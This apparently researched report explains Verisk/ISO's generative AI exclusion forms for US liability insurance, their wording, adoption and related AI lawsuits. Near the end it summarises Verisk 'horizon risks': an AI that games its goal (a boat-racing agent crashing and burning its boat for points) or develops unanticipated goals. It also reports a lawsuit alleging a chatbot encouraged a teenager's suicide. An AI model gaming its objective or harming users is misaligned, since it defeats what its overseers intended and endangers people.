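# Why Verisk's ISO unit wrote generative AI exclusions for liability insurance

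## What do ISO's generative AI exclusions remove from a policy?

ISO's generative AI exclusions are three optional forms that let a US insurer stop covering injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI under a business's liability policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the US insurance data and analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording and files it with state regulators. It drafted the exclusions in 2025 for use from January 2026.

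The exclusions mainly affect the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the basic cover that pays when a business is liable for certain injuries or damage to others. A café, for example, has one in case a customer slips on a wet floor. The policy normally also pays for lawyers to defend the claim, whom a small business may need long before the question of damages comes up.

Bloomberg Government's *Insurers' Fight With Litigation Funders Hits Liability Policies* (2025) describes ISO's forms as widely used, and the law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, notes the industry's "heavy reliance" on them. Some insurers write their own wording, but they then have to follow the law in every state where they sell and file each change with the regulator themselves. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review*, written for its insurer clients, indicates how much work this involves: about 2,000 filings in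 the year, more than 780 new or revised policy forms, and some 17,600 legislative bills analyzed. ISO also pools claims data from many insurers, which helps them set prices. Shared wording also means that once a court has ruled on one insurer's clause, every other insurer with the same clause knows roughly how its own would be interpreted.

### From a draft to a policy

ISO usually shows new wording to advisory panels of insurers for comment before filing it. Some of the wording also goes into Verisk's Forms Incubator, a library of draft forms that the panels have already seen, including some that ISO has no plans to file. ISO's Core Lines staff and Verisk's Emerging Issues team, which researches new risks for insurers, drafted the AI exclusions, according to the agents' association Big "I" in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

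On July 17, 2025, ISO announced that it was submitting a package of general liability forms to the states, with a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026, according to the circular tracker of the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025). ISO sent out final copies on August 5 but cautioned that it was not yet putting the forms into effect anywhere (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Each state handles such a package under its own rules and at its own pace. The Texas Department of Insurance, for instance, lists October 30, 2025 as the date it approved or accepted a companion rule for the new endorsements.

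The forms do not change a business's coverage until an insurer adopts them, often through a filing of its own, and attaches them to that business's policy, typically at renewal. An insurer may choose not to adopt them, or it may adopt them and attach them only to some policies, such as a software company's but not a bakery's.

### What the three forms change

A CGL policy has two main coverages. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", defined as a list of specific wrongs that includes defamation. Each coverage has a list of exclusions, which remove particular kinds of claim. The new forms are endorsements, documents that change a policy's terms once the insurer attaches them. They add only an exclusion to one or both lists and a definition to go with it.

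| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if the claim arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL policy | Bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A), and personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) |
| CG 40 48 | CGL policy | Personal and advertising injury only (Coverage B) |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products/completed operations policy | Bodily injury and property damage |

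Products/completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a business has already sold or work it has already finished. Some businesses buy it as a separate policy, and CG 35 08 is written for those policies. An ordinary CGL policy usually includes the same protection within Coverage A, so a contractor whose CGL policy carries CG 40 47 loses that protection for AI-related claims through CG 40 47 alone.

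The operative part of CG 40 47, which PropertyCasualty360 reprints along with the other two forms, is one sentence for each coverage. Under Coverage A, the policy no longer pays for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and the sentence for Coverage B matches it. The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based" system or model that learns from data and can "create content or responses". They give text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is open-ended.

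The AI exclusion does not list related kinds of negligence that it also excludes, whereas the assault or battery exclusion in the same 2025 package lists eight, from hiring to supervision. The AI exclusion also doesn't require the policyholder to be the one using the AI, or to know about it, and it sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed. Its scope therefore depends on the definition and on the words "arising out of".

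The definition also leaves unclear whether some AI systems are included. Alan Lyons, in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), illustrates AI risk with a miscalibrated vision system that lets defective goods through on a production line. Such a system sorts things and creates nothing that most people would call content. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a "response", though the word "generative" in the form's title suggests otherwise. The insurer W.R. Berkley's separate "absolute" AI exclusion, for professional and directors' liability policies, clearly includes the vision system. It applies to any machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs, and the definition that Jones Day quotes names predictions and decisions as examples.

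ISO's plans extend beyond general liability and are furthest along for the umbrella policy, which pays once a claim has used up the limits of the policy beneath it. ISO submitted an umbrella package in July 2025, again with a proposed date of January 1, 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The notice does not list the endorsements in the package. But Verisk describes its generative AI endorsements as "filed by multiple lines of business", and Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts six ISO forms published that month, three more than the general liability set, so an umbrella version was very probably among them. The July 2025 package is separate from the wider umbrella revision that Sugrim (2025) lists, which has a June 2026 edition date and reaches some states only in April 2027.

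Verisk planned to add a generative AI exclusion later to the businessowners policy, a package of property and liability cover for small and midsize firms. It expected to submit that revision in the second half of 2026, and also planned an exclusion for farm policies but gave no date. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether ISO has submitted either. Rosanes reports state filings in which some insurers already include AI exclusions in businessowners lines, presumably in their own wording.

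### Three invented claims

An imaginary company sells and installs water heaters, has a chatbot on its website, and uses a language model to draft its paperwork.

One day the chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a named competitor's heaters have failed safety inspections, and the competitor sues for defamation. Without an AI exclusion, the claim belongs under Coverage B, and the insurer would ordinarily defend the company and pay any damages up to the policy limit. Other exclusions still apply, such as the usual one for statements the policyholder knew to be false, but nobody at the company knew what the chatbot would write. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can refuse the whole claim. CG 40 48 would have the same effect, because defamation falls under Coverage B. There is very little room to argue about causation, because the AI's output is itself the defamatory statement.

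A company's language model might draft an installation guide that omits the step for fitting the pressure relief valve, and a customer who follows the guide might be burned. Burns are bodily injury, so without an exclusion the customer's claim would fall under Coverage A. CG 40 47 excludes that claim. CG 40 48 is narrower and leaves Coverage A unchanged, so a company that could persuade its insurer to accept that form instead would keep this protection.

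A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, a company that sells AI software for investigating workplace accidents, describes a less straightforward injury claim. As Rosanes (2026) summarizes it in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, an employer uses AI to investigate incidents or plan safety fixes, and the output later contributes to a worker's injury. CG 40 47 could bar that claim too. But a standard CGL policy already excludes most injuries to the policyholder's own employees, which fall under workers' compensation, so CG 40 47 would normally matter only if the injured person worked for somebody else, such as a subcontractor on the same site.

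In the last claim, the chatbot tells a customer that a heater is refundable for 90 days when the limit is 30. The customer returns it on day 60, is refused a refund, and sues for the price. Nobody is hurt, no property is damaged, and a wrong answer about refunds is not one of the wrongs on the Coverage B list, so the CGL policy would normally not pay, with or without CG 40 47 attached. The company would need a different kind of policy, such as errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial loss from mistakes in a business's services. A specialist AI policy might also work, such as one from a firm named Testudo that Big "I" describes as covering a third party's financial loss from errors in AI outputs.

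Much of what businesses worry about with chatbots is bad information that costs somebody money, and the ISO exclusions mostly don't change coverage for those claims. Still, PropertyCasualty360 concludes that attaching any of the exclusions will generally reduce coverage, because the policy did not specifically exclude generative AI claims before.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

In the defamation and burn claims, the AI is clearly the source of the harm. Much business use of AI is more marginal and often goes unnoticed. The insurance broker Gallagher notes in *What construction companies should know* that AI tools are increasingly part of routine work such as estimating and scheduling. A builder may not know which of its programs use generative AI.

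Some commentators read the form very broadly. A presenter at a webinar covered in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned of "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". Rosanes writes that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could find a later claim on that project excluded, because the exclusion depends on a connection to AI, not on how much of the work AI did. But Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, quoted in the same article, says the exclusion could apply if the AI-assisted work "contributes to a later claim". That condition matters because ISO's exclusion depends on whether the damage arose out of generative AI, and the use of an AI tool somewhere on the job does not establish that it did.

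Suppose the water heater company uses a language model to help prepare an estimate for an installation, and a pipe later floods the customer's kitchen. If the estimate specified the wrong pipe and the installer used it, the flood arose out of the AI's output on almost any reading. If the model only wrote the cover letter and the installer botched a joint, the AI had nothing to do with the flood, and the insurer should pay. But suppose the model underestimated the hours, the installer rushed to keep to them, and a fitting stayed loose. The flood might not have happened without the low estimate, but most people would say the loose fitting caused it.

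An insurer has a decent argument for refusing to pay for the rushed job, because many US courts in other insurance disputes have read "arising out of" to require only some causal link, not the main cause. ISO could have chosen narrower words or set a threshold, but did neither. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes an insurer denying coverage whenever a claim refers to AI, though under an "absolute" exclusion rather than ISO's form. Some insurers may try the same with ISO's form, but that would be hard to defend because ISO's text requires a link between the AI and the injury. Lawyers who advise insurers tend to emphasize the forms' usefulness. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* cites Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, who sees them as an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risk.

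Policyholders' lawyers start from the rules courts use to interpret insurance policies. According to Jones Day, an insurer must draft an exclusion in clear language, and a court should read it narrowly, in favor of coverage, giving words their ordinary meaning. On that approach, a loose fitting is still ordinary carelessness, and a business should not lose the coverage it has always had for such mistakes because it made incidental use of AI. The insurer also generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which may be difficult when AI played a small part and nobody kept a record of it.

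Jones Day still advises clients to try to strike "arising out of" from AI exclusions before they sign, and to ask for an exception for incidental use. Its lawyers would have less reason to use a client's bargaining power to remove the phrase if they were confident that a court would read it narrowly.

Courts have probably not ruled on ISO's wording yet. Lyons still writes of "the Coming Coverage Fights" in the December 2026 issue of *Insurance Journal*. Insurers could first use the forms in January 2026, and a case reaches a judge only after someone has suffered a loss and made a claim against a business, and the business's insurer has declined to pay.

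## Why did Verisk say insurers needed the exclusions?

Verisk's basic explanation is that insurers asked for the exclusions. According to Big "I", insurers wanted "underwriting tools", meaning forms that let an underwriter change what a particular customer's policy covers. Verisk described the forms as a way to "generally exclude this emerging exposure", with "exposure" meaning a possible source of claims. Most of the detail comes from Joseph Lam, Verisk's vice president for general liability, who helped write the forms and discussed them with three trade publications between fall 2025 and July 2026.

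In American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Lam said Verisk had no specific risk scenarios in mind when it created the exclusion, but wanted to give its customers "full flexibility" in dealing with a new technology. Lam expected some insurers to decide they had the in-house expertise to keep covering AI under their general liability policies, and others to decide they didn't and exclude it.

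Another exclusion in the same 2025 package, for human trafficking, came with a more specific reason. PropertyCasualty360 cites the federal law that lets trafficking victims sue those who knowingly profited from the crime, and reports that ISO expected such suits to affect liability insurers increasingly. For generative AI, PropertyCasualty360 explains only that wider everyday use may lead to more injury and damage. That may still be a good enough reason, because most CGL policies are "occurrence" policies, which pay for harm that happens while the policy is in force even if the victim sues years later. An insurer that waits for AI claims before excluding them will already have sold several more years of coverage.

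In July 2026, a year after ISO submitted the forms, Lam defended the exclusions more fully to Insurance Journal. Lam said the technology would introduce exposures "never contemplated before" and that insurers appreciated more flexibility to address them. An insurer takes on an exposure in return for a premium, Lam said, and has to be willing to accept that exposure at that price. Without exclusions, Lam said, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

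A landscaping firm, for example, might start using a chatbot to advise its customers. An underwriter who can't estimate what the chatbot might cost in claims could charge the firm more or turn it down. CG 40 47 lets the underwriter exclude the chatbot and still insure the firm against other accidents, such as a mower throwing a stone through a window. The firm is better off with this policy if the alternative was no policy at all.

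It is much less clear whether that was the real alternative. Insurance Journal's article gives no example of an insurer refusing a business because of AI, and before 2026 insurers routinely sold CGL policies without ISO's exclusion to businesses that used AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, relays reports of some insurers declining AI-related exposures entirely, but it is mostly about cyber, technology and management policies. Lam's point about premiums is harder to dispute. If an insurer never charged for AI claims, it has no reason to lower the premium when it excludes them, but the landscaper then pays the same premium for less coverage.

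### Silent AI and silent cyber

Lawyers and commentators usually explain the exclusions by pointing to "silent" coverage, which is coverage that may exist only because a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk. Lam's quoted remarks do not use the term. A CGL policy covers broad kinds of harm largely regardless of which tool caused them, so without an AI exclusion it treats the burn from the AI-written installation guide as if an employee had written the guide.

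Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that traditional liability policies may cover AI risks for this reason. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, goes further and treats it as generally agreed that today's business policies cover AI.

Some insurers already seem to be paying for AI-related losses. Souter's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* describes a global survey by the broker Gallagher, published in February 2026. One in five of the insurance professionals who responded said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those clients had full coverage for it. Most policy wordings did not address AI specifically. The survey included many kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show how often CGL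 policies paid, but it suggests that silent coverage occurs in practice.

Commentators see "silent cyber" as the precedent. About twenty years ago, according to Lyons, insurers found that their standard property and liability policies were covering hacking and data-breach losses they had never priced. Businesses had successfully argued that the policies covered such losses because they did not explicitly exclude them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers then added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI.

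Insurers' experience with cyber risk gives them a good reason to settle the wording before claims arrive, but it is a weaker guide to how an exclusion will affect customers. A data breach is a fairly distinct event that a business can insure separately. Fenwick points out that AI risk may be more diffuse, because it can come from employees' everyday work and suppliers' software as well as from companies that build AI. An AI exclusion can therefore remove coverage for small parts of many ordinary claims, and it is harder to design a separate policy that restores all of that coverage.

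### Did the forms only clarify the policy?

PropertyCasualty360 says that ISO's general liability products do not contemplate exposure from generative AI, and that ISO is adding the forms "to clarify this intent". It also concludes that attaching the forms will generally reduce coverage, which seems to contradict the first claim, because a policy that never covered AI would have no AI coverage to reduce.

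Both statements can be true. Whether a policy "contemplates" a risk depends on what its drafters had in mind and what insurers thought they were charging for, but whether it covers that risk depends on its wording. Nobody drafting liability policies in the 1980s had air fryers in mind either, yet a CGL policy would still ordinarily cover a manufacturer whose air fryer burned a customer.

Courts generally start from the policy's wording and give little weight to an intention the insurer never stated. If a reasonable person could read the wording in two ways, courts usually choose the reading that favors the policyholder, because the insurer could have chosen clearer words. So an insurer would probably lose if it refused to defend a chatbot defamation claim under an unamended CGL policy on the ground that it had never considered chatbots. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can rely on an express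 exclusion. The form does "clarify" the insurer's intention by stating it in terms a court can enforce, but the customer loses coverage that a court would probably have upheld.

PropertyCasualty360 qualifies its conclusion about the assault or battery exclusion in the same package, unlike its conclusion about generative AI. It says the assault or battery form reduces coverage only "to the extent that" existing exclusions do not already apply. This makes sense because a standard CGL policy already excludes injuries that the policyholder intended.

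The choice of word could matter in disputes over older policies. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a Policyholder Pulse article by policyholders' lawyers, notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies were broader. The lawyers argue that if an insurer needed an AI exclusion in 2026, its 2022 or 2023 policy may well have covered AI claims. Occurrence policies can pay long after they expire, so that argument could be worth money for years. An insurer would therefore prefer to say that the exclusion only confirmed what the policy had always meant, or that it added the exclusion as a precaution to avoid a lawsuit over the point. A court might accept that explanation of the insurer's motives, but it would still have to decide what the older policy's words covered.

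Jones Day also questions the premise. Its lawyers describe many AI exposures as traditional risks that simply involve new technology, and say that an autonomous vehicle accident, for example, often fits naturally within general or product liability insurance. Liability policies are meant to cover harms like defamation and burns, even though it's fair to say that insurers "never contemplated" chatbots. Lam's point is stronger as a claim about price, because insurers know roughly how often people defame competitors but don't yet know how often chatbots will.

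### Why generative AI, and whose definition?

Verisk could have excluded AI of every kind, as W.R. Berkley did in its "absolute" exclusion. In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, Gale, a reporter for the news service The Insurer, asked Lam why Verisk hadn't. Lam replied that businesses had used artificial intelligence "for decades", and that several of Verisk's customers had said generative AI "tends to present unique risks". Those customers' comments led Verisk to develop the exclusions.

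The quoted answer does not specify the unique risks. Together with Lam's remark about having no specific scenarios in mind, it suggests that Verisk acted on its customers' general unease and left them to work out the details. A better argument, close to Lam's, is that generative AI has had far less time to produce claims than older AI, such as fraud detection software. If older AI has been causing claims for years, those claims are already in the records insurers use to set prices.

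Gale adds that a generative AI exclusion lets insurers respond to recent problems, such as defamation and invented facts in AI-written content, without also excluding established technology. Gale thinks Berkley's definition is so wide that even a statistical model might meet it. The narrower approach could miss some well-known AI risks, and Gale's example is biased algorithms in hiring or lending software. This matters little to general liability insurers. Jones Day expects claims over a discriminatory hiring tool to fall under employment practices or directors' and officers' insurance, not a CGL policy.

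Verisk wrote in its filing that ISO's definition of generative AI was "generally based on existing definitions provided by government sources and NAIC definitions". The NAIC, or National Association of Insurance Commissioners, is the organization of US state insurance regulators. But Gale could not find any existing definition that closely resembled ISO's, and concluded that it appeared to be original.

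These accounts are compatible, because a definition "generally based on" another need only resemble it. Berkley's definition borrows more openly. Gale traces it to a 2023 definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of 38 countries, and finds part of it similar to a definition of generative AI in a 2023 White House executive order. ISO's definition shares the term "machine-based" and a list of content types with Berkley's, but leaves out the idea that a generative system imitates the data it takes in. It also adds the word "responses", which an insurer would need to argue that a vision system's "pass" falls under the definition.

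Copying a regulator's definition would not necessarily have been better. CSIS notes that the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, presumably one of Verisk's sources, applies to insurers' own use of AI. A broad definition does little harm there, because each extra system it includes is one more for an insurer to supervise, but in an exclusion each extra system reduces coverage. Verisk had good reason to write a narrower definition, but "create content or responses" isn't obviously narrower.

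ISO's wording still compares well with some insurers' own. Gale found that Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content a tool produces.

### Are insurers using the forms?

If the exclusions are the flexible tools that Lam describes, insurers should differ in their choices about them. Big "I" reported that Verisk's staff expected rapid adoption. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance specialist Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo would have benefited greatly if they had.

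Insurers moved quickly to get permission to use the exclusions. Rosanes reports that the marketplace Trades Coverage reviewed state filings and found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 and a peak of 413 supporting filings in February 2026. By April, Rosanes writes, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt ISO's forms or their own equivalents. But the published figures measure several different things.

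| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4,078 records by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, from Trades Coverage) | State-level filing records for generative AI exclusions, in several kinds of business insurance |
| More than 60 insurers in 2026 (CSIS) | Property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions |
| More than 80% (CSIS, from the news site The Information) | Share of requests to exclude AI, from subsidiaries of large insurers, that state regulators had approved by April 2026 |
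| Over 41% approved, under 1% rejected (Big "I", from the filing tracker Insuraviews) | Regulators' decisions on generative AI exclusions, in data from January 1 to April 21, 2026 |

None of these is a count of policies. According to the headline of a September 2026 article by Rosanes, ISO's exclusion was "already on thousands of CGL policies", but the figure in the article is the 2,369 filing records. Those records also cover umbrella, businessowners and other policies. If each record is one insurer's filing in one state, about fifty nationwide filings would produce that total. A single record in force could correspond to ten thousand policies with the exclusion or to none, so the headline may well be true, but the filing data can't confirm it.

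The 80% and 41% approval rates cover different sets of requests, so they don't contradict each other. Regulators had rejected few of the filings in Insuraviews' data, so most of those not approved were presumably still waiting for a decision. Both figures show that regulators have mostly not blocked the filings. Insurers don't necessarily use the forms they have permission to use. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case, which fits Lam's description.

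People in the market described a slow start. Lerner's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, published in April 2026, quotes John Farley of Gallagher's cyber practice as saying that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh called the market restrained about drastic changes in either direction. Kara Higginbotham of the insurer Zurich thought it was unnecessary in most cases to amend policies for AI. All three work mainly in cyber or professional insurance, so they may know less about general liability. Still, their accounts are hard to reconcile with Lewin-Smith's 95%.

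Competition is one reason for insurers not to use the exclusions. McMullin expects insurers to quickly adopt some kind of AI exclusion across most types of insurance, but warns that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive when nearly every customer uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge more for it. Gale advises insurers that use broad exclusions to prepare for a backlash from brokers and clients. A large customer with a good broker can threaten to switch insurers, but a small contractor may not notice the new exclusion until it has a claim.

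The exclusions leave insurers a choice, and so far they don't all seem to be making the same one. But ISO gave them less than "full flexibility", because the forms can only remove coverage, and the only narrower exclusion for a CGL policy is CG 40 48. An insurer that wanted to cover AI claims up to a lower limit, or only for customers who check their chatbot's answers, would need other wording. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to do something like this by making exceptions for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit.

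Seven large insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings in Insuraviews' data, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and similar "excess" policies. The presenters took this to mean that insurers were protecting their highest layers of coverage first and that exclusions in primary policies would follow.

Renewals will show whether they were right, though the results may take some time to become public. Speaking to Insurance Journal in July 2026, Lam expected the exclusions to help stabilize the market but did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

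## Which legal claims did Verisk's researchers expect?

Lam had no specific scenarios in mind for the exclusions, but Verisk's Emerging Issues team had been describing possible AI claims since about 2023. In *Assessing the Liability Risks of Generative AI*, Eleanor Bragg and Greg Scoblete described how businesses that build or use the technology might be sued. Their slides are undated, but the talk probably took place about two years before ISO announced the exclusions. The latest source they cite is from May 2023, and PropertyCasualty360 described an ISO roundtable with nearly the same outline that summer.

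The team also helped draft the exclusions, and its research may well have influenced them, but Lam did not give that research, or any lawsuit, as a reason. Big "I", the agents' association, introduces the forms by describing lawsuits over copyright and a child's suicide, but this is its own explanation of the background. The court cases discussed below illustrate how unsettled the law is, but Verisk did not cite them as grounds for the exclusions.

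### From flawed data to a lawsuit

Bragg and Scoblete begin with the material developers use to train a model. It may contain copyrighted work or leaked personal records, and the model may reproduce either in its answers. Biased training data can lead to biased output. A model can also "hallucinate", or produce something false that sounds right.

The researchers then consider claims against businesses that rely on the flawed output. A client could sue a financial adviser for negligence over bad advice, and a company could face claims that it misled people if its AI-assisted accounts leave something out. A hospital might face a malpractice or discrimination claim, and a manufacturer that used AI to design a car might be liable for a defective product. In their slides, the researchers answer "Somewhat" to whether businesses can reduce these risks. Human review and testing help, but they won't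 catch every flaw, and a business may not notice that something it bought from a supplier involves AI.

The second half of the talk covers criminals' use of AI, such as cloned voices, and the possibility that AI will make lawsuits cheaper to bring. The talk ends with three "horizon risks". Proxy gaming is when an AI system pursues its assigned goal in a way that causes unexpected harm. In PropertyCasualty360's example, a system that had to score points in a boat-racing game did so by repeatedly crashing into other boats and setting its own on fire. Emergence is when a system develops abilities or goals that nobody anticipated. An intelligence explosion would begin once a machine could design a better machine than itself, which could then design a better one still. The mathematician Irving John Good described this idea in 1965.

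Bragg and Scoblete mention an intelligence explosion in only two words on a slide, and ISO's forms don't mention it. It's hard to know what an underwriter should do about one. The earlier slides are more useful to an insurer. They outline what could go wrong, but don't estimate how often it would happen or how much it would cost.

### Claims that belong under other policies

A CGL policy would not pay for most of the claims in the slides, even without an AI exclusion, and the researchers didn't suggest that it would. In an article based on the team's work, Verisk's Eric Gesick (2023) named general liability as one of five kinds of insurance that generative AI might affect, along with directors' and officers', professional, employment practices and product liability.

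| Risk in the slides | Policy that would usually respond | What a CGL policy might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Media or intellectual property | Infringement in the business's own advertising |
| Leaked personal data, or misuse of someone's likeness | Cyber or media | Publishing material that violates a person's privacy |
| Bad legal or financial advice | Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Usually nothing |
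| Misleading accounts or compliance reports | Directors' and officers' | Usually nothing |
| Biased hiring | Employment practices | Usually nothing |
| A missed diagnosis | Medical malpractice | Usually nothing, if the policy excludes professional services |
| A defective design | Product liability, often within the CGL policy itself | Bodily injury and property damage |

In most of the "nothing" rows, the victim loses money or an opportunity but suffers no physical injury or damage. Insurers could also exclude some of these claims long before 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2016) lists one endorsement that excludes employment-related practices and another that excludes professional services the insurer names in the policy.

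Coverage for privacy claims is less clear. Coverage B includes publishing material that violates a person's right of privacy, so a chatbot that reveals a customer's medical history could lead to a covered claim. But insurers often remove much of this coverage with other endorsements. ISO's latest general liability revision, for policies written from October 1, 2026, also comes with an endorsement that amends the definition of personal and advertising injury, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026).

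The best evidence in the researchers' later work concerns bad advice. At a Verisk webinar on June 10, 2025, five weeks before ISO announced the exclusions, Scoblete said that at least 121 lawyers or litigants had filed legal briefs with errors attributed to generative AI, according to Carrier Management. Scoblete asked whether law was really the only profession that needs accurate work and feels pressure to produce it faster.

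Deloitte Australia later refunded part of the $290,000 price of a government report that contained AI-generated errors and fake citations, American Banker reported. If a client sues over work like that, though, the claim goes to the firm's professional liability insurer. Some of the 121 presumably represented themselves, so they had no client who could sue them.

The team's more recent analysis also extends well beyond general liability. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) cites the team's estimate that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some impact on insurance. The estimate is not limited to one kind of policy. One of the article's main examples is a flaw that let an office AI tool read and summarize confidential information, a risk the article links to cyber, professional and management liability.

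### Copyright

Courts have not settled whether copyright law allows a developer to train a model on protected work without the owner's permission. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024 over its use of pirated books. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, but did not extend that permission to pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

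Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). A different judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent for the rest of the industry. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges either, so another AI company could still lose over books it had paid for.

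A standard CGL policy would almost certainly not have covered Anthropic's payment. Coverage B includes copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own "advertisement", and copying books to train a model is not advertising. The standard form also excludes most other intellectual property claims.

Bragg and Scoblete thought users of generative AI might also be liable, and named coders, designers and advertisers. If a coder's AI tool copies someone else's software, a CGL policy would not cover the claim, because the code is not an advertisement. An advertising agency or web designer would have little more protection, because the standard form excludes nearly all Coverage B claims against businesses that advertise, publish or design websites for others.

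A business that advertises its own goods is in a stronger position. The water heater company might put an AI-generated picture in its brochure, and a photographer might recognize it as a copy of their photograph. Under an ordinary CGL policy, the insurer should defend the company against the photographer's claim. The insurer could refuse if either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 were attached to the policy.

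### Defamation

Defamation does not appear in the 2023 slides or in the published accounts of the roundtable and webinar. This is surprising, because defamation is one of the AI claims that a CGL policy most clearly covers. It was also litigated early. In 2023, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT, summarizing a legal complaint for a journalist, falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

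A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the court did not think a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist admitted not believing the claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes. Walters would have lost anyway, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), because a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

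Those facts make Walters a poor guide to cases in which people believe the AI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says customers canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, according to PPC Land. Google had moved the case to federal court by that July, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). The case's status in late 2026 is unclear.

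Judges have let other suits against Google proceed. In July 2026 a judge refused to end a case by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit proceed. Keene, an author, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a revised complaint on October 14. Neither ruling decided whether Google is liable.

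A German court held Google responsible for false statements in an AI Overview. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly, but the judges found that nothing warned readers the content might be unreliable, according to Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. German law doesn't bind American courts, but the decision shows that judges can reject a defense that helped OpenAI in Georgia.

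Google probably couldn't have claimed on a standard CGL policy for any of these cases. PropertyCasualty360 (2013) explains that the form's internet provisions exclude chatrooms, bulletin boards and internet-type businesses. The standard wording names internet search and content providers, which clearly describes Google and arguably OpenAI.

Having a website doesn't make the water heater company an internet business. Its insurer might invoke the chatroom exclusion, but software that answers one customer at a time isn't much like a room where customers talk to each other. The insurer would have a better argument if the company had learned that its chatbot was defaming a competitor and left it running, because the exclusion for knowing falsehoods might then apply. Google's and OpenAI's own CGL policies would probably exclude the defamation claims against them, but those lawsuits still help insurers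 of ordinary businesses judge how courts treat AI defamation.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts developed the rule for physical goods. If an AI system is a service rather than a product, an injured person generally has to prove carelessness, which is harder. Scoblete, citing data from George Washington University, told the 2025 webinar that plaintiffs had filed at least 11 product liability suits over generative AI. But he said some lawyers questioned whether product liability law would apply to virtual AI products.

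Garcia v. Character Technologies is the best-known test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after a chatbot on the Character.AI service allegedly encouraged him. Garcia sued in October 2024 and argued for strict liability, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025, a few weeks before Scoblete's webinar, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects the ruling to lawsuits over addictive social media, in which plaintiffs also focused on features the companies designed.

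The parties settled in January 2026 and the judge dismissed the case, so no jury considered Garcia's claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement filings for this and similar suits contained no admission of liability. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time. Future plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

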